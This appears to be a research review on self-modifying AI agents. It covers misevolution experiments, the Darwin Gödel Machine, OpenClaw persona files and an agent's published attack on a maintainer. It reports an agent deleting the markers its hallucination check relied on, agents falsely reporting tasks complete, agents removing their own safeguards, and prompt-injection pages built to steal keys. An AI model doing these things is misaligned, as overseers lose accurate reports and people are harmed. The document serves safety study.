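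Weak models had trouble using the skills. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When it did load one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus, according to a model that judged the runs. In one task, the skill explained how to turn an essay into an audiobook and listed other speech programs to try if the first failed. The first failed, but Qwen3-32B never tried the others and eventually reported that the task was complete, although it had produced no valid recording.

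Lin and colleagues suggest that strong models gained less because they already solved most of the tasks. This is plausible for SWE-bench Verified but not for SkillsBench, where Opus 4.6 started at 25.6% and gained at most 5.8 points, while Haiku 4.5 gained 15.1 points. Perhaps the skills mostly contained things Opus already knew.

Three of the models also used updates that they had written themselves, which is the case closest to an agent changing its own behaviour:

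| Model as both writer and user | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.2 | +3.4 | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.4 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 | −0.7 | +1.1 |

Eight of the nine results are positive, though several are small enough to be chance. They probably understate the effect of the finished harness, because the average includes early tasks that the agent attempted when the harness had few updates. Self-written skills can therefore help with later tasks, although they didn't in *SkillsBench*, where agents had to write their advice before trying the task. The agents here could learn from completed work.

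### Whether stronger models change themselves faster

Lin and colleagues found that stronger models weren't reliably better at writing changes to skills, prompts and memory files, and that the strongest models usually gained less from such changes than mid-strength models did. This is evidence against the fear that stronger models will pull further ahead with each round of self-modification, at least for changes of this kind.

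Weaker models did not catch up. Even with its best writer, Qwen3-235B scored at least 18.6 points below Opus 4.6 with its worst writer. The writers couldn't change the agent's tools or the program that runs it. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 could edit the whole harness, and it still made large gains.

The models in this experiment are also several generations old, and newer systems write much better skills. *SkillAlchemy* (2026) tested machine-written skills with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. With these skills, the models averaged 55.8% on the 87 SkillsBench tasks, 1.5 points more than with human-written skills. The machine-written skills did worse on media tasks, where they described the general procedure but often left out exact settings for the steps most likely to fail. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 66.5% with skills from *Skill∞* (2026) and 61.2% with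 human-written ones.

Both results come from systems designed to create or improve skills, so they don't show that a model does this well when simply asked. They also compare machines with people rather than strong writers with weak ones, so they don't show whether the small differences between writers persist in newer models.

A stronger or more expensive model may not always do best with skills. In November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first on Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026) leaderboard for agents with skills, scoring 69.8% at $0.09 per test. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% at $4.52 per test. These are final scores, not gains from using skills, so DeepSeek may have been better at these tasks without skills, or it may have used the skills better.

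A skill that adds only a few points to a strong model's score may still strongly influence what the model does. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, Opus 4.6 followed the skills it loaded about five times as often as Qwen3-32B did. If that tendency extends to bad instructions, a harmful skill could affect a strong model more than a weak one.

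## Experiments on whether self-written tools and memories make agents less safe

After an agent changes its own harness, a higher score on programming tasks doesn't show whether it still refuses to write malware or still protects a customer's data. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). They introduced the term "misevolution" for unintended harmful changes of this kind, which can arise from the agent's ordinary work without an attacker or deliberately bad training examples.

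Shao and colleagues examined four parts of an agent that can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, which is the sequence of steps the agent follows on each task. They found misevolution in all four. Only the results for tools and workflows are evidence about self-written code, because a memory is stored text and changing the model means changing its weights.

### Weights and memories

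Shao and colleagues studied changes to the model by comparing systems before and after training on tasks the systems had set for themselves. One system, Absolute Zero, invents programming puzzles, solves them and learns from the results. Its safety declined gradually during training, although the puzzles contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another system learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures. After training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites.

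The first memory experiment used a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. It then received 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the notes and 54.4% with the notes. The share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the notes, it neither refused nor completed the remaining 25%.

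In the second experiment, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. In each of 40 cases, a model received a list of past actions with feedback on them, followed by a new request in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. For example, a record of good ratings for refunds could lead a service agent to offer refunds to people who hadn't asked for them. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Seven models gave no unsafe answers without the memories, but with them an average of 71.8% of answers were unsafe.

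An agent can also form such a memory by itself. Shao and colleagues had one agent serve simulated customers for 100 rounds and checked its behaviour on ten test requests along the way. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then became much less safe. Shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The experiment tested one model in one scenario, so it shows that such a change can happen but not how often.

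### Tools and workflows

The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could save a tool while doing it. The second task was similar, but the same method could be dangerous, for example because the archive held a file that would end up outside the intended folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

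Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases, with an average of 65.5%. The paper's introduction gives the figure as "over 76%", slightly above the worst model's result. On average, the stored tool itself had a security flaw in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it carelessly, usually by leaving out a check that the new task needed.

In one of the additional cases that Shao and colleagues wrote by hand, an agent made a tool that finds personal information in customer records, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records, but the list didn't include age or postal code, which can be enough to identify a patient. Like the script that deletes files ending in "(1)", the tool worked for its original purpose and failed when the agent applied it more widely.

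The workflow experiment started with a system that answered each programming task in one step. A program called AFlow rewrote the system's workflow 20 times, guided by test results on harmless programming tasks. The best version made three separate attempts and then had the model combine or choose among them. The system's refusal rate for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

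The new workflow did not mention safety. Its last step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request is often the most harmful one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent also gained code for making several attempts and picking one, but its benchmarks contained no harmful requests, so they could not detect such a side effect.

### The same tests on newer models

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory repeated the tool and memory tests with 11 newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found unsafe tool reuse in 24% to 56% of the 25 cases. They also tried adding reminders to the prompt. For tools, the reminder told the agent to treat stored tools and downloaded code as potentially unsafe. The results for four of the models show how little the two tests agree:

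| Model | Unsafe tool reuse | With a reminder | Unsafe customer service, no memories | With memories | With memories and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 52% | 0% | 90% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of unsafe tool reuse of all 11 models, but the memories made all of its customer-service answers unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four memory domains but reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases. These results suggest the two tests measure different weaknesses. A model has to detect that a misleading record of past rewards conflicts with what the customer or the company needs in order to resist it, whereas avoiding a flawed tool requires finding a bug in code the model already treats as working.

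The reminders had mixed effects. On tool reuse, they lowered the average unsafe rate across the ten models tested from 43.2% to 35.2%, a drop equivalent to two cases out of 25. Half of that improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro. On memory, a reminder reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from 100% to 0% but made no difference in customer service. Kimi K2 became less safe in sales with the reminder.

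Reminders helped some models much more with other people's code than with their own. In a test where agents came across public software with hidden malicious code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to refuse it in 86% of cases without a reminder and in 3% with one. Its rate of unsafe tool reuse was 40% with or without a reminder. A likely reason is that malicious code is easier to recognise once the model looks for it, whereas the model had already missed the flaw in its own tool when writing it.

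### What the tool and memory tests leave out

Liu, Yu and colleagues report that unsafe tool reuse was 0% for every model before self-evolution. It had to be 0%, because a case counts only if the agent reuses a stored tool, and agents start with none. A useful comparison would give the same model the same sensitive task with an empty tool library. If the model writes equally flawed scripts from scratch as often as it reuses unsafe tools, then saving tools has not changed the failure rate.

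The 2025 experiment has the same gap. Both experiments show that agents store flawed tools and use sound ones carelessly, but neither shows that storing tools makes agents less safe.

Each model in the memory tests also answered without memories, which provides a baseline. In customer service, adding memories raised the share of unsafe answers from 0% or 10% to at least 90% for ten of the 11 models, which is too large a change to be chance. The sales results are harder to interpret because ten of the models already gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of cases without memories, whereas Shao and colleagues had found none in their own tests. The difference may come from the newer models, the cases or the judging.

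The researchers also chose the memories, selecting ones in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback. The tests therefore measure how readily a model follows such memories once it has them. The 100-round simulation is only a small start on finding out how often an agent would collect them in normal use.

The samples are small too. Each case counts for 4 percentage points in the tool test and 10 in each memory domain, so Kimi K2 did worse on tool reuse with a reminder by a difference of three cases. If the 25 tool cases were a random sample of such situations, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 43% for GPT-5.2 and 37% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. These intervals overlap, even though the two models had the best and worst scores.

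In the 2026 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge, and one of the models it judged was its own successor. Shao and colleagues had also used a human judge for their memory cases. A model can reasonably judge whether an agent offered an unwanted refund, but it is harder to say what counts as "unsafe" in a sales conversation.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

The coding agent that came to refuse much less often had learned only from harmless programming work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on seven models, with better controls. The agents stored lessons from harmless tasks on websites or in simulated homes, and then faced harmful requests. Their weights did not change. With the stored lessons, all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks.

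A longer prompt can make a model behave worse whatever it contains, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. On a benchmark of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of requests at first, 51% with the lessons and 38% with the extra instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 22% with the lessons and stayed at 17% with the extra instructions. So the content of the lessons caused the increases.

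They then read the cases where a model had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. Most of the lessons described how to get something done, and hardly any described when to stop. A routine such as "open the cupboard, then place the object inside" is harmless by itself, but it encourages the agent to act when it should refuse.

On the household benchmark, 39% of Claude's switches happened because the lessons helped it produce correctly formatted commands. It had apparently been safe before only because its commands didn't work. An agent that becomes more capable in this way can do more harm even if it is no more willing to do harm.

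Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests too. Agents therefore need lessons about when to refuse, which adding more refusals to memory doesn't provide.

All of this concerns remembered text, but skills are closer to self-written code because they often include scripts. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a similar effect in skills. Five agents refined their skills on harmless tasks, and the system kept the revisions that did best on other harmless tasks. The agents got better at those tasks and also carried out more harmful requests. A clear procedure for calling tools and recovering from errors is useful for both harmless and harmful tasks.

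### Following a bad skill into a later task

An agent with unsafe skills might also do harm when the user asks for something innocent. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this experimentally. In its example, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. The agent turns the work into a skill. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files again.

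For an unsafe procedure to carry over into a later task, the agent must write it into a skill, find that skill during the task and follow it. Mao and colleagues recorded each step separately. They tested four agents with up to six methods of building skills, for a total of 21 combinations, all using MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious and half harmless. It then started a new session with three harmless tasks, keeping only its skills.

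| Step | Combinations in which it happened |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote an unsafe skill | 21 of 21 |
| It retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session | 19 of 21 |
| It did harm in the new session | 15 of 21 |

Unlike the tool tests, this experiment had a baseline of agents that worked through the same tasks without saving any skills. These agents did almost no harm in the new session, so the harm must have come through the skill library. Three people checked 450 of the runs and agreed with one another about 94% of the time. A second model, used as an independent judge, agreed with their majority about as often.

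The malicious tasks caused most of the harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In two combinations that they studied more closely, however, the rate was already 16% before the agents had seen any malicious tasks, and it rose to 35.3% after three.

The small average effect of harmless work is consistent with the findings about harmful requests because the studies measured different things. Mao and colleagues counted harm that agents introduced themselves during innocent tasks, while Zhao and colleagues counted how often agents obeyed harmful requests. Experience from harmless work seems to make agents more willing or able to obey such requests, but it rarely makes them do damage that nobody requested.

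The rate of harm also depended heavily on the method used to build skills. EvoSkill led to harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks, depending on the agent, while SkillOpt led to none with any agent, although it also produced unsafe skills. Misevolution is therefore not a fixed property of a model that saves its own procedures.

Mao and colleagues tested a filter that removes unsafe steps from skills as the agent writes them, and later retires skills that cause harm. With one agent and two methods, it reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4%, but the agent's task completion rate fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that checked only whether skills were useful reduced harm to 8% and raised the completion rate to 72%. Much of the harm apparently came from poor skills that ordinary quality control would have removed.

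### A perfect score on a hallucination check

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its score by disabling the test. The developers had noticed that the model sometimes pretended to use a tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one example in which the agent wrote a fake log of passing unit tests that it had never run. The log became part of its context, and the agent later took it as evidence that its code worked.

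The developers asked the system to fix this. They put special markers in the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points on a task, one for avoiding such imitations and another for using tools whenever it called the model. Its final score was the average over three programming tasks.

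Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached 1.67 by making real improvements, such as removing invented tool results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers used to detect hallucinations, despite an instruction not to change them. The check then found no hallucinations, even though they were still occurring.

The model may not have meant to cheat. The agent couldn't see the checking code while it edited itself, and a comment in the edit described the change as a move to a more structured log format. The edit could have been a careless clean-up that happened to disable the check, and the scoring then rewarded it. But the developers saw this kind of gaming more often when the agent could read the checking code, which suggests that agents use what they know about a test.

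A self-modifying system that favours high scores will favour an agent with a broken check, whether or not the model intended to break it. The result is the same as for the realistic agent that marks every task as finished in its log. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a benchmark can miss a change in behaviour if the standard used to select updates has also changed. In this case the developers found the deletion because the system keeps a record of every edit.

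### How a flaw can pass from one version to the next

In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a program could pass a flaw on to its own later versions. His example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. Programmers normally use an existing compiler to produce the next one. Thompson imagined a compiler that secretly added a back door to a login program. It also detected when it was translating a compiler and put the same behaviour into the new one.

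A programmer could then read every line of the new compiler's source code and find nothing wrong, because the flaw was in the old compiler that translated it. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." An agent that loads its own tools may not meet this condition, because an earlier version of the agent wrote them. If that version had already picked up a bad habit, the later version may inherit it.

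In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) let the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents improve themselves on flawed benchmarks that rewarded an insecure programming habit. Some agents wrote the habit into their own instructions or tools and then applied it to ordinary tasks that didn't call for it, while agents that had evolved on sound benchmarks did not.

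The habit often survived when the agents went on to evolve on clean benchmarks, because those benchmarks didn't penalise it, though they didn't reward it either. Even a benchmark designed to test security in general didn't remove it. Tests that targeted the particular flaw worked better, but they removed the habit completely in only one of the three systems.

Reviews by other models provided limited protection. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a committee of models examines each proposed change, and it approved the insecure ones because they raised the score. In one run, the agent described its new rule as bad for security and suggested softening it, but the rule stayed. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer concerned only with security, it accepted the first insecure change and objected to the next. The agent then wrote safe code on all the test tasks.

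In early trials, the unaltered Darwin Gödel Machine produced no tools that carried the flaw. Its instructions call for general improvements and discourage changes that suit only a particular benchmark. The researchers saw the effect only after they had altered those instructions, which an outsider could not have done. They regard the protection the instructions gave as accidental, because the developers had written them to prevent overfitting, not to improve security.

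Thompson's compiler is a useful comparison, but what an agent passes on to later runs is less reliable and easier to inspect. The compiler would reproduce its flaw every time, whereas an agent may drop or ignore a rule, and different models responded differently to the same benchmarks. The compiler's flaw was also invisible in the source code. An agent with a frozen model keeps its inherited habits in prompts and tools that people can read, although someone has to read them to notice a problem.

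### Error, weak tests, outsiders and the model's own aims

An agent can become less safe because it made a mistake, its evaluator rewarded the wrong thing, someone interfered, or the model was pursuing its own aims. The experiments provide much stronger evidence for some of these explanations than for others.

The simplest explanation for most of the flawed tools is unintentional error. The agent that missed ages and postal codes in medical records gained nothing by it, and its tool had been adequate for the customer data it was written for. Models make similar mistakes in code for users, but when they write code for their own use, the same mistake can recur in later tasks without anyone asking for the code to be reused.

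There is strong evidence that a weak evaluator can cause harm. The refund habit earned good ratings, the missing markers produced a perfect score, and the skills refined on harmless tasks passed every test the system ran on them. In each case, the harmful change counted as an improvement by the standard in use. An evaluator that included harmful requests, or that the agent couldn't affect, would have caught at least some of these changes.

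The evidence for outside interference is the best controlled. Mao and colleagues greatly reduced the harm by removing the malicious tasks, and Roesner and Kohno found the insecure habit only in agents that had evolved on flawed benchmarks. But the researchers supplied the bad material in both cases, so the results show what can happen to an agent but not how often it happens.

None of these experiments shows a model changing its harness to serve its own aims. Liu, Yu and colleagues place their tool and memory tests under the heading "Uncontrolled AI R&D", which they define as models appearing to follow the goals set for them while secretly pursuing others. Their results don't support that description. A model that offers refunds because its notes link refunds to high ratings is following the record it received, and a model that reuses a buggy tool probably hasn't noticed the bug.

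Shao and colleagues suggest three causes, none of which requires the model to have hidden aims: shallow safety training that wears off easily, too much trust in past experience, and a strong tendency to finish the task and please the user. They tested only the second, by telling agents to treat memories as references, not rules. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, so excessive trust is probably only part of the explanation.

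The experiments would also have had trouble detecting a model's own aims. In nearly all of them, the harmful action was also the one that earned a reward, finished the task or followed a stored instruction, so models with and without hidden aims would have behaved alike. A better test would let an agent change its harness in a way that could protect the model's own preferences but would lower its score, and check whether it made that change repeatedly.

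## Deployed agents that edit their own instructions, and what developers permit

In the safety experiments, researchers chose the tasks and often the memories. An agent in everyday use may run for weeks and chooses much of what it stores. The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free program by Peter Steinberger that attracted a large following in early 2026. It connects a language model of the owner's choice to messaging apps, files and a web browser. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw agents install tools they need and keep running whether or not anyone is talking to them. A timer also lets them act on a schedule, so they can change their own files while nobody is watching. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, one owner describes an agent that sends a briefing every morning and reminders about work twice a week.

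### What an agent keeps for itself

An OpenClaw agent keeps its lasting material in a folder called the workspace, mostly as plain text. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files and when the agent receives them:

| File | Contents | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions and rules | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
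| USER.md | The owner's preferences and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Only in the owner's main private session |
| Daily logs | Notes from each day | When the agent reads them, ideally today's and yesterday's |
| Skills folder | Stored procedures | When the agent opens one |

A skill in the workspace takes priority over any other skill with the same name, including those that come with OpenClaw. If an agent saves its own email skill there under the same name as one the developers supplied, OpenClaw uses the agent's version instead.

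The instruction files influence the model only as text. For example, AGENTS.md has a section for notes about tools, but deleting a tool from those notes doesn't remove the model's access to it.

Other products have similar arrangements. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, also has a SOUL.md file for how the agent talks, a memory for facts and an AGENTS.md file for each project's rules. Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant, has the personal skills folder described earlier.

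### From one edit to the next session

Suppose an agent looks after its owner's software project and asks permission before answering each comment from a stranger. The owner writes, "You don't need to ask me every time." The agent then adds the line "Reply to comments without asking" to SOUL.md. The new instruction goes further than the owner's request, which was only for fewer questions.

The harness changes from $H_{t-1}$ to $H_t$ as soon as the agent saves the file, but the current session may continue with the old instructions. Hermes assembles its context when a session starts, so an edit to SOUL.md takes effect only after a restart, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*. Until then, the agent still has the owner's remark in its context and may stop asking because of the remark alone.

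In the next session, the harness loads the new line with the rest of the file. The model no longer has the conversation that led to the edit, and the line doesn't show whether the owner or the agent wrote it. When a stranger comments, the agent replies at once, and it will still do so next month.

An agent's owner can read and edit its persona file on OpenClaw's settings page, but the strangers who get the agent's replies can't see it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the version of this file that a new agent starts with, includes a request that the agent tell the user if it changes the file. The agent can remove this request when it edits the file, and nothing enforces it while it is there.

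Deleting the line undoes the edit from the next session on, but it doesn't remove replies the agent has already posted. The owner may also be able to restore an older version of the file. If Git, a program that records the history of files, is installed, OpenClaw sets it up for every new workspace. Git can restore only saved versions, and OpenClaw leaves the timing of saves to the owner's instructions, so an owner who never asks the agent to save may have no older version to restore.

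Restoring SOUL.md may not be enough either, because the agent may have written the same lesson in its daily log or built it into a skill.

### What agents changed after two days on a forum

Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory studied such edits in the same report as their tool and memory tests. They let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours using Moltbook, a forum for AI agents where people may read but aren't supposed to post. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior*, agents visit every few hours and decide whether to post.

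The agents ran on four open-weight models. Each agent started with a SOUL.md file in which the researchers set a low, medium or high level of caution. They instructed low-caution agents to trust others unconditionally and high-caution agents to verify what they were told.

What the agents learned on the forum ended up in their context, new text files, logs, Python code, SOUL.md and skill files. An owner who checks only SOUL.md would miss much of it.

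How much the agents rewrote SOUL.md depended on the model. MiniMax-M2.1 made the most changes, while the weaker models read the forum without altering the file. Agents that started with the most cautious file mostly left it unchanged, so the owner's starting text can limit later self-editing.

Liu and colleagues measured this activity by the number of lines changed. They do not report how often agents made edits entirely unprompted. That rate would be hard to define for an ordinary OpenClaw agent, because the default persona file it receives at the start of every session ends with "This file is yours to evolve".

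The researchers then tested whether the changes made agents easier to manipulate. They built 30 web pages with hidden instructions designed to take control of an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Twelve pages imitated parts of a site for OpenClaw users, and 18 imitated outside services such as banks and hospitals. Some of the instructions were meant to make the agent hand over its access keys, and some were meant to plant a secret password in its long-term memory.

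| Model | Successful attacks with the original file | With the rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

All four models resisted slightly better after the change, but they all used the same rewritten file, which the MiniMax agent had produced from the medium-caution version. The experiment therefore tested the other three models with another agent's edits rather than their own. It also tested only one rewritten file, and a different agent's rewrite might have weakened resistance.

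Across the four models, successful attacks fell from 35 to 24 out of 120. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The results are stronger evidence that this rewrite did no serious harm than that it helped.

The forum's posts may explain the improvement. Of the 100 most popular posts, 38 discussed safety or attacks, and Liu and colleagues suspect that people had heavily influenced what the agents were reading. An agent that spends two days reading warnings about scams may well write itself a note to be careful. It might have written something very different after two days of reading advice on getting rich, just as the customer-service agents learned to give refunds from records in which refunds were rewarded. The study had no comparison group of agents that rewrote their files after reading something else, so it can't separate the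 effect of self-editing from the effect of the reading material.

Liu and colleagues tested only the changes to SOUL.md because changes elsewhere were hard to reproduce. They would have missed any bad habit an agent had picked up in a skill or a piece of code.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). It later published an apology.

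The agent's owner then came forward anonymously and released its SOUL.md file. Shambaugh examined the file and the owner's statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to write a blog about its work. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication, and that they usually sent the agent only a few words at a time.

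The case attracted attention partly because the agent might have written its own combative personality. Much of the wording in its persona file can be traced to text that OpenClaw's developers have published. One source is a prompt in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, which an owner can paste into a conversation to have the agent rewrite its persona file. Another is a fuller version of the default file, which appears in the *system prompt* documentation for Moltis, a different agent program.

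| Text in the agent's file | Closest published text | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| "This file is yours to evolve." | Default file, identical | OpenClaw's developers |
| "An assistant with no personality is a search engine with extra steps." | Fuller default file, one word different | OpenClaw's developers |
| "Stop hedging with 'it depends.' Commit to a take." | Rewriting prompt, almost identical | The developers' words, added by the agent or the owner |
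| Rules on brevity, humour, swearing and bluntness | Rewriting prompt, almost identical | The developers' words, added by the agent or the owner |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | None | Probably the owner |
| "Always support the USA 1st ammendment and right of free speech." | None | Probably the owner |
| "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." | None | Unclear |

The spelling mistakes are the best evidence that the owner wrote some lines, because language models rarely misspell words. The owner said they didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had entered the file or changed. They also said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The agent may have picked up the line about bullying there, but there is no direct evidence for this.

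The pronouns in the lines that resemble the rewriting prompt are another clue. In the prompt, "I" is the owner, who asks the agent to speak up "If I'm about to do something dumb". In the agent's file, the owner is "you" and the agent is "I", as in "I'll say so". An agent following the prompt would naturally make this switch, although a person could have made it too. If the agent did follow the prompt, it wrote those lines at its owner's request, using words from OpenClaw's developers. But OpenClaw may have published the prompt only after the incident, in which case the resemblance needs another explanation.

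The rules missing from MJ Rathbun's published file may matter as much as the ones someone added. The fuller default file has a warning to be careful with emails, tweets and "anything public", and the current default has an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody requested. MJ Rathbun's file has neither. Instead, it has a single rule against being offensive and leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The rewriting prompt instructs the agent to delete every rule that could appear in an employee handbook, and a warning about public statements fits that description well. So the agent might have removed its own safeguard while following a request for a livelier personality.

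The agent was unsure who wrote its persona file, SOUL.md. In a post about its configuration, it wrote, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." Its account is weak evidence unless its files recorded who made the edits. Saved versions of SOUL.md would show when each line was added, and session transcripts would show who asked for it. Shambaugh had only the record of the agent's activity on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code.

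### What caused the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Two observations favour the first explanation. The agent's research and long posts appeared faster than a person could have produced them, during 59 hours of continuous activity. Its posts also used straight apostrophes, while the owner's statement used curly ones.

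These details are good evidence that a model wrote the post, but weaker evidence that nobody told it to, because the owner could have sent a short message at any point in those 59 hours. The owner is anonymous, has a reason to play down their role, and could have invented the persona file.

The 75% also covers two different possibilities. The owner may have written a combative persona that the agent acted out, or the agent may have gradually edited itself into that persona, which would be a case of misevolution. Shambaugh thinks what happened was somewhere between the two and doesn't give separate odds for each.

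Even a complete history of the file wouldn't show that the edits caused the attack. The owner more directly influenced whether the agent asked before publishing. When the agent reported comments on its work, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". An agent with the default persona might have published the same post after enough such replies. The owner also switched between models from several companies, so both parts of the pair $(f, H)$ varied.

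The incident is a single run with no comparison, so it can't separate these causes, but an experiment could. Researchers could set up a mock project that rejects the agent's code, then run the agent 100 times with the default persona file and 100 times with the edited one. If the agent published an attack in 2 runs with the default file and 20 with the edited one, the edits would explain most of the attacks. If the numbers were similar, the cause would more likely be the model or the owner's messages.

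This run also became known because it was striking. Incidents like this show that something can happen, but not how common it is. Suppose agents respond to one in 10,000 rejections with a public attack. Out of 50,000 rejections, about five would lead to attacks, and only those five would make the news.

Some striking stories about agents may be untrue. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter repeats one about an agent with the goal "save the environment" that allegedly locked its owner out of every account, and a reader asked whether there was any convincing evidence for it. The newsletter also warns that pranksters may have written some Moltbook posts. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

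Selective reporting can also hide problems. If the agent in the earlier example stops asking before it replies to strangers, and most of its replies are harmless, nobody will write about it. Misevolution researchers are most concerned with gradual changes like this, which are the least likely to become news.

### Permission to change and approval of a change

OpenClaw's developers encourage self-editing. They ask the agent to tell its owner about a change but don't require it to wait for approval. Their personality guide recommends keeping operating rules in AGENTS.md and using SOUL.md only for voice and style. This separation is hard to maintain in practice. For example, the advice not to let humans "bully or intimidate you" affects both an agent's tone and what it does when a maintainer rejects its code.

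Anthropic's approach starts with the model's training. In January 2026, the company published a constitution for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave and why. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that a user had earlier got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite an internal version that wasn't in its prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the model's training. People called it the "soul document", but unlike SOUL.md, which an agent can rewrite, the constitution influences the model through its trained weights, which an ordinary agent can't edit.

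The constitution gives the highest general priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. An agent can still change itself, but whether a change undermines oversight depends on whether the responsible people have approved it and can still reverse it. Oversight remains intact when an agent saves a rule that its owner asked for in a file the owner can read and correct. An agent that deletes the request to report its edits, so that the owner won't notice later ones, undermines oversight even if it changes only one line.

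A model's training also limits what a persona file can do. In the Moltbook study, the same rewritten file left one model vulnerable to none of the 30 attacks and two others vulnerable to ten. An owner who switches models, as MJ Rathbun's owner did, changes the agent's trained behaviour without editing the file.

It is harder to tell what an owner has approved when the agent has general permission to edit its own instructions. An owner who accepts OpenClaw's default file agrees to self-editing before knowing what the edits will be. MJ Rathbun's owner went further and told the agent to manage its own reminders and respond as it liked, and later couldn't say when two important lines were added to its persona. If the agent wrote those lines, it had permission to edit the file, but there is no sign that anyone approved what it wrote.

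## Code that changes a model's weights or builds its successor

An ordinary agent can rewrite its persona file but has no access to its weights. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, edit a copy of its own weights by writing Python code. The system blocked the usual training methods, so every new weight value came from code the model had written. This is the clearest case so far of self-modification in the narrow sense.

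### How the model edited itself

Each session began with a report on how the model had answered 256 practice math problems. The model then worked in turns, where it could run code that read or replaced weights, inspect the numbers inside the network as it processed a text, or have the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems.

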